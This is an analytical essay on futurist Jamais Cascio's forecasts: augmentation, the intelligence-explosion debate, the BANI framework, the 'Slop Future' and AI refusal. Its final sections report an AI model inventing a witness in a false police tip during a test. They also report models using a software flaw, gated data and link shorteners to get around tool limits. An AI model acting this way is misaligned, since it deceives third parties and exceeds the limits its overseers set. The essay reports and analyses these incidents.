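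Whether or not the pills work, Cascio's account of why people would take them is persuasive. As in sport, anyone who refused them would face stiffer competition from those who took them. He expected a population "stuck in overdrive", rather than the doped, placid one of *Brave New World*, and thought it would use some of its extra ingenuity to invent stronger drugs. He thought bans would fail because, with any technique for beating rivals, "shutting it down is nearly impossible".

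Cascio had used the same reasoning about states in 2004, and it leaves individuals very little choice. He also wrote that there was "no going back" from the flood of information. One MetaFilter reader praised him for balancing the dangers and benefits of augmentation "along with the very real inevitableness of it", even though Cascio objects to claims of inevitability.

Cascio thought that if augmentation went far enough, people might see themselves as living in a new epoch, which he called the Nöocene. The name comes from the noosphere, a collective consciousness that the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected to emerge as human minds interacted more deeply. Cascio expected that by 2030 most professions would use simulations every day, digital assistants would handle some conversations, and political arguments would be fiercer but far subtler than those of 2009. The rich would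 get many of the tools first, though he believed competition would eventually spread them. Some societies would prefer drugs, some digital tools, and some neither, so groups might come to think in very different ways. With a little over three years to go, his forecast about assistants looks likely to prove right, but political arguments show no sign of becoming subtler.

Cascio saw no good argument that a mind could never run on a machine, and when he guessed at a date he leaned towards 50 years, or about 2059. He suspected that a stand-alone artificial mind would be "more a tool of narrow utility than something especially apocalyptic". He found the theory of explosive self-improvement unconvincing because it rested on too many assumptions about behaviour and the nature of the mind. He also argued that the advances that produced such a machine would improve the tools people use to think,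 so "we could always be a step ahead" and AI might be "just a sideshow".

### Could people stay a step ahead?

Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger, replied at length, writing of Cascio's position, "I just don't understand it." The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology and other advanced technologies, quoted that line in *Smart Cascio article in Atlantic* and offered to explain. It said that engineers would invent intelligence piece by piece, and people would use each piece as it came, rather than AI appearing all at once as a single humanlike being. It added that machines would almost certainly overtake any individual but could not overtake civilisation, because they would be part of it.

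This is a more careful version of Cascio's claim, but it is partly true by definition. If a company's machines did all its research and its staff could no longer follow the work, civilisation would still have become smarter, even though the people in it would not be a step ahead of anything. Augmentation also does not clearly rule out a singularity, since Vinge's 1993 essay listed amplifying human intelligence as one way a singularity might come about.

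Staying ahead also requires a person with a machine to do better than the machine alone. That was true in chess for a while. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament open to any mix of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Within about a decade, the best programs gained very little from a human partner.

Cascio's hope of surviving the century depended on smarter people making safer choices, and other readers online questioned whether they would. Those who agreed with him thought that if everyone were 1% smarter, nobody would notice in daily life, but the economy might grow faster and governments might make fewer mistakes. Sceptics answered that people use their intelligence to defend the beliefs they cherish. One added that accidents with biotechnology or AI would probably come from fairly clever people who meant well, so a world with more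 of them might be more dangerous. Stanovich and West (2008) give the sceptics some support. They found that many biases, including favouring arguments for one's own side, were about as common among people with high test scores as among others.

### How fast could machines improve?

Cascio dismissed the intelligence explosion in a sentence or two. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued against it much more fully. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

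He notes that most advocates imagine a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than an average person. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20. Reaching it within months requires each doubling to take less time than the last, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. If the first doubling takes nine months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 18 months. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad describes, intelligence has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

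Growth like this can stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a model published in 1960 it would have become infinite in November 2026. That month has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved medicines in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept chips improving on schedule only by using far more money and labour. He concludes that predicting an explosion requires exceptionally strong evidence.

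The obvious reply is that machines able to do research would supply the extra labour. An intelligence explosion would then depend on whether that labour grows faster than the problems get harder, and we can't determine that from population curves or drug budgets.

### The expectation against 2026

Part of the augmented world has arrived. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Cascio expected better tools to relieve people of surplus information, but Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck shifts to later ones, such as testing and checking.

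He was wrong about the stand-alone machine. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that one of the company's models had found, without human input, the core of a method that overturned a standard assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is. Some other results look more like partnership. Radar Digital (2026) reported that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team of Google DeepMind agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. The computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) did valuable work simplifying and strengthening a proof, but an Anthropic model had produced the original.

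In 2009 the Foresight Institute thought the hardest part of AI would be a "fluid, intuitive" manager to direct the routine skills, and that machines would lose much of their advantage there. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a similar skill, choosing what to investigate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a fixed coding program ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts, which a "tool of narrow utility" should not have been able to do. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but that is less than a year of data, and Thorstad's population example is a warning against extending the trend very far.

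People still disagree about whether an explosion will follow. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind, and gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Automating all work is not quite the same as creating a mind, but even this slower forecast falls well before 2059. Cascio's doubts about an explosion could still prove right, though his timetable looks far too slow.

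None of this refutes Cascio's 2004 argument about human choice, which did not depend on machines being weak. Thorstad's chip figures even support his argument. If companies had to spend ever more to keep chips improving, then one of the best-known examples of technological progress was never a law of nature, and investors could have stopped paying for it. The computing used in AI research also depends on people, who approve the budgets, build the data centres and decide which problems the machines work on.

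Cascio has lost the reassurance in his 2009 essay that people could let the technology run because they would always be ahead of it. Without that lead, people have to make the important decisions before the machines act, or slow the machines down until someone has checked their work. Checking is one of the stages where Codreanu and colleagues see the new bottleneck in science. A laboratory or state that waits for checks gives its rivals time to catch up, and Cascio thought in 2004 that no state would accept that.

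## What does Cascio say about AI in the 2020s?

Cascio's recent writing about AI is much gloomier than "Get Smarter" was in 2009. He still expects machine minds to do a lot of good eventually, but he thinks the systems now on sale make people less capable, and he objects to companies putting them into everything. He set this out in an interview and two short essays while developing BANI, in which AI is one of the things people can no longer understand.

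### BANI and VUCA

Cascio began work on BANI in 2018. People he spoke to had always been unsure about the future, but now they felt that things they had once understood were "spinning wildly out of control", as Cascio (2023) puts it in *A Taxonomy of Chaos*. The usual term for disruption was VUCA (volatile, uncertain, complex, ambiguous), which came from the US Army War College in the late 1980s and spread to business consultants after the attacks of September 2001. Cascio complained that VUCA was no longer much use as a label for disruptions because it now described every ordinary day.

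Few people noticed when Cascio first presented BANI in late 2018. After the pandemic began, a friend pushed him to publish, and he put the essay "Facing the Age of Chaos" online in April 2020 (on the 29th, according to the podcast Soonish). In an interview with Sirius (2025), in *From VUCA to BANI*, he says thousands of people a day were soon reading it. The first enthusiasts were mostly in Brazil and the rest of Latin America, followed by South Asia. He thinks people still use VUCA where systems mostly work, and that BANI appeals to those who feel overwhelmed.

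The four terms are:

- **Brittle:** a system looks strong, and may work well, until it suddenly breaks. Cascio's example is guano, the bird and bat droppings that 19th-century farmers used as fertiliser. Countries fought over islands covered in it, and then artificial fertiliser made it worthless.
- **Anxious:** a system presents people with problems that have no good solution, or with choices they cannot undo, so they stop trusting it. His example is "malinformation", a mixture of lies, errors and gaps that often works by making people doubt something true.
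- **Nonlinear:** causes and effects do not match in size or speed. Carbon emissions warm the planet only after a long delay, so people struggle to connect the two.
- **Incomprehensible:** nobody can properly explain how a process reached its result. Here Cascio uses machine learning, and a self-driving car that repeatedly mistook the moon for a traffic signal.

The guano example is poor because it is historically inaccurate. Fritz Haber first demonstrated his method of making ammonia from air in 1909, and factory production began in 1913. By then Peru had long since dug up most of its best guano, and farmers had spent decades switching to nitrate from Chile. People could see the guano shortage coming, whereas the failure of a brittle system is supposed to surprise nearly everyone.

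*Navigating the Age of Chaos*, a 2025 book for leaders of organisations by Cascio, Johansen and Williams, pairs each condition with a helpful quality that starts with the same letter. It recommends being bendable when systems are brittle, which includes keeping reserves for emergencies, and responding to anxiety by being attentive to one's own fears and other people's. "Neuroflexible" people improvise and experiment when effects are out of proportion to causes, and "interconnected" people draw on many points of view when something makes no sense. Cascio told Sirius that the last word was going to be "inclusive", but he and his co-authors changed it because so many people objected.

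### What the framework can do

In January 2026, Cascio wrote that BANI describes how people perceive the world, not the world itself. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, where he defines all four terms as kinds of system and warns that a BANI world "cannot be fixed". Business writers also use the idea differently. Pandya (2024), in *Brittle, Anxious, Nonlinear, and Incomprehensible*, presents BANI as a fact about the times, partly because change has sped up.

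The newer reading resembles one by Jeroen Kraaijenbrink, a *Forbes* contributor quoted in Leadership Reverie's *Welcome to the age of chaos* (2024). He wrote that people are only now losing their illusions of strength, control, predictability and knowledge, and that the world has not become more brittle or incomprehensible. Cascio's 2026 article describes the loss of much the same illusions.

The two readings call for different evidence. If systems really are becoming more brittle, power grids or supply chains should be failing more often or more badly, and someone could count the failures. If only the experience has changed, surveys could track it. Cascio offers neither measurement. He calls BANI "descriptive, not prescriptive" and told Sirius that it is "not quantitative or mechanical". He wants it to give people a shared language for what is happening to them and to reassure them that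 they are not imagining it. Its spread suggests that it does this well.

It is less clear that BANI improves on VUCA. The blogger at Leadership Reverie went through all four terms and was still not sure the two differed significantly. Primecz (2024), in *Paradigmatic reflections in cross-cultural management to make sense of a VUCA world*, writes that many social scientists ignored VUCA because they thought consultants had created it to sell their services, and that no studies show where and when its four conditions occur. The same criticisms apply to BANI, which came from a consultant and has no agreed test for any of its terms. Cascio's own objection to VUCA may apply as well. He told Sirius that BANI offers a likely picture of the next few decades, and if everything stays brittle and incomprehensible for that long, those words will no longer distinguish one situation from another either.

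VUCA also has the practical advantage of helping managers choose a remedy. Primecz describes work by Bennett and Lemoine, who matched each of its four conditions with a different remedy: agility for volatility, better information for uncertainty, restructuring for complexity and experiments for ambiguity. Cascio said that all of his responses "boil down to a willingness to be adaptive", so managers have much less to gain from distinguishing a brittle system from a nonlinear one.

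His guesses about causes, which he did not put in the book, may be more useful to researchers because they could be tested. He suggested to Sirius, adding that he was "probably wrong," that people now see the acute symptoms of chronic problems without context, that algorithms choose what they read in order to sell advertising, and that wealth and power are concentrating in fewer hands, while environmental systems are under heavy stress.

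A 2026 incident gives a sense of how BANI applies to an AI case. On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 came up with example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), although the website contained no description of the killer. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

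The test's rules were brittle because they looked adequate until the model reached a page they did not cover. The police now have a new reason to be anxious about tips. The outcome was nonlinear, since a trivial exercise ended in a public statement about grieving families. It is also hard to comprehend why a model would invent a witness. All four BANI terms fit, but they would fit most accidents. Anthropic cannot learn from them how often this happens or what to repair first, and BANI has no term for the part that worked, the spam screening.

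### The "Slop Future"

The book's responses are largely advice on how to be resilient, and Cascio thinks AI is making that harder. *The current form of AI can actively weaken every characteristic* (Cascio, 2026) begins with what resilience requires. People have to know what they want and be able to act on it. They need to understand how things work and might fail, think critically, and notice trouble. They also need backups, and enough money and emotional strength to carry on while a system is down. Ideally, they can share ideas freely.

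Cascio believes machine minds could support all of these abilities, but that current AI can weaken them all and in some cases "seems intentionally designed to do so". He points to chatbots that flatter users or encourage suicide, and to a "measurable decline in critical thinking skills". He also cites made-up answers, which he considers intrinsic to language models.

Some of this bears directly on his list. A chatbot that flatters people makes it harder for them to recognise a bad idea, and one that invents facts is a poor guide to how anything works. But he does not go through the list item by item, so his claim about "every characteristic" goes further than his argument. He does not explain the point about backups, but the Sirius interview suggests an explanation. He complains there about chief executives who replace writers and programmers with AI and get worse work, and a company that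 has done this also has fewer people to fall back on when the AI fails. The decline in critical thinking is harder to support, because he cites no study. The research available when he wrote was mostly short experiments and surveys about people's own habits, which cannot establish a lasting loss.

In the rest of the essay, Cascio explains why he expects bad AI to last. The people with ethical objections, such as artists, environmentalists and regulators, have little power. So much money is invested in the technology that the biggest companies would probably survive a crash. Fabricated answers may stop mattering because engineers fix the problem, people correct the machines' mistakes, or everyone gets too tired to care. Cascio compares the result to internet advertising, which is intrusive and barely works, yet pays for much of the internet. Most people put up with it and a knowledgeable minority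 block it. He expects "a world of getting by", with enough entertainment and just-good-enough results to keep most people from objecting. He calls this the Slop Future, after the common word for low-quality machine-made text and pictures.

He does not think this is inevitable. Flattery, "AI girlfriends" and damage to people's thinking could cause a backlash, or companies that use AI for surveillance could go too far and lose money through bad publicity. But after 30 years of forecasting, he does not count on people changing their nature. He told Sirius that his old technology forecasts had held up fairly well, while those that relied on people changing their behaviour to improve the world had nearly all been "terribly, hilariously wrong". So his best hope is that someone will build AI with most of the benefits and far fewer of the drawbacks. This may be realistic, but it leaves the solution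 to the industry he has just criticised. The essay question asked what people must do right now, and he says very little about that. He was more direct with Sirius, mainly advising people to stop making AI part of everything "even vaguely digital".

Cascio's view of the technology has also shifted, and parts of it now look wrong. In January 2025, he called large language models "spicy auto-correct" because, he said, they choose a plausible next word without understanding anything. His example was an AI answer that water is still liquid at 27°F because it freezes at 32°F. He predicted that engineers would solve or at least control the problem of invented answers. A year later, he thought nobody could ever trust this kind of AI completely, and that transformative AI was probably a couple of decades away. The mathematical proofs that language models produced during 2026 are very hard to explain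 as auto-correct. They weaken his argument about resilience less, since people may stop checking a machine's work because it is usually good.

The essay appears in a chapter on complacency and convenience in Anderson and Rainie's (2026) collection, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*. Elon University researchers invited more than 4,000 experts to take part between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. At least one question was answered by 386 of them, and 251 gave written answers. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* gives the latter figure as 249. The sample was not random. The researchers had identified about half of the invitees during earlier studies, and invitees could share the link, so the percentages describe the respondents, not experts in general.

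The respondents were less pessimistic than Cascio. Most (82%) expected AI to play a significantly larger role within ten years, but 53% thought most people would be somewhat or very resilient in adjusting to it. Another 45% thought people would be only a little resilient or not at all. Anderson and Rainie also report that the "vast majority" want a coordinated resilience infrastructure, but no multiple-choice question in the published results covered that. Of the essay writers who answered a question about whether they had used a language model to help them write, about a quarter had.

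### Who can say no?

Cascio gives his clearest account of what better AI would look like in a November 2023 essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center. He describes four scenarios for 2040, in which AI's role depends on two uncertainties that he summarized as "can humans say 'no' to AI, and can AI say 'no' to humans?"

| Scenario | Can people say no to AI? | Can AI say no to people? | AI's place in society | Human-level AI, if it exists |
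|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful Choices | Yes | Yes | Institutions are open about AI and respect people's rights | Becomes a partner |
| AI as Infrastructure | Yes | No | Important but mostly under human direction, like corporations | Unlikely to exist |
| Angel on the King's Shoulder | No | Yes | Rulers use AI as an ethical guide or monitor | Becomes a caretaker |
| And Then It Got Worse | No | No | AI does what it is told, largely out of sight | Grows "pretty resentful" |

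The second question comes from American military training, which teaches service members to recognise and refuse illegal orders. Cascio admits that the training has not worked perfectly, but he values the ideal and asks how anyone could teach it to an autonomous weapon, and to autonomous AI in general. He thinks a system could do this without a humanlike mind, by predicting the results of an instruction and detecting any that are illegal.

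Cascio did not expect AI to cause a cataclysm on its own. If an AI apocalypse came, he wrote, the AI's operators would have caused it, probably without meaning to, through greed and short-term decisions. He thought putting profit first would very likely lead to the fourth scenario, and that people would then get angry at the machines when they should blame the institutions using them. The resentful machine in that scenario fits awkwardly with this view. If it acted on its resentment, its operators would have provoked the disaster, but the machine would also be making decisions.

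Cascio doubted that anyone would program AI to refuse instructions without legal pressure, and thought it would probably take "some awful event" that a refusal could have prevented. Developers have gone further than he expected. ChatGPT already refused some dangerous requests when he was writing, though this mainly protected the public and OpenAI from misuse by customers. Cascio's soldier has to refuse a commander, and a company would find that kind of refusal much harder to build into its own product.

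*Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, introduced the constitution that Anthropic uses in training its general-access Claude models. In it, Anthropic draws nearly the same comparison as Cascio. People who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to be a similar check, even if the request comes from Anthropic. However, Claude should generally put safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, ahead of its other aims, including ethics, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Claude may therefore decline an order, but it should not resist people who want to correct it or shut it down. Similarly, soldiers may refuse an unlawful order but may not take over the regiment. The constitution covers only general-access models, so it does not settle what a specialised military system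 should do, which is the question Cascio started with.

OpenAI puts more weight on doing what people ask. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, the company makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its models' behaviour, within firm boundaries it sets. It treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. The other values are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained that more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

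The Philadelphia tip came from this kind of gap. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in October 2025, so the incident is not a fair test of the constitution. No one had ordered a false statement, so the model had no illegal order to refuse.

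The operator's conduct still explains much of what happened. Anthropic chose to run the test on live websites, wrote the incomplete rules and took more than two months to notice the result. Cascio had said that the harm would probably be unintended, so his claim can hold even if nobody wanted it. Greed seems to have had little to do with it, but carelessness is consistent with what happened. The company has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is sure its monitoring works.

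Cascio's claim about operators is convincing about responsibility, but much weaker as an explanation of why the model made up a witness. Most people with the same instructions would have known not to invent one, and no operator can list every bad idea in advance. An operator is responsible for a model as an owner is for a dog that bites, but anyone who wants to prevent a repeat also has to understand the model.

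Other incidents fit his scheme less well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. The company says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. Cascio treats an AI's ability to disobey as a safeguard, but here the problem was that the models did not respect limits. Persistence does not explain the police tip very well, because no rule prohibited the form.

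Cascio's second question, in full, is broader than the comparison with soldiers. He asks whether an AI can recognise that its actions could violate the law or human rights, and refuse to carry them out "even if given a direct instruction". That includes actions nobody ordered, and by that standard the model failed. The answer to his other question was also no, because the Philadelphia police never had a chance to refuse a part in the test and did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.
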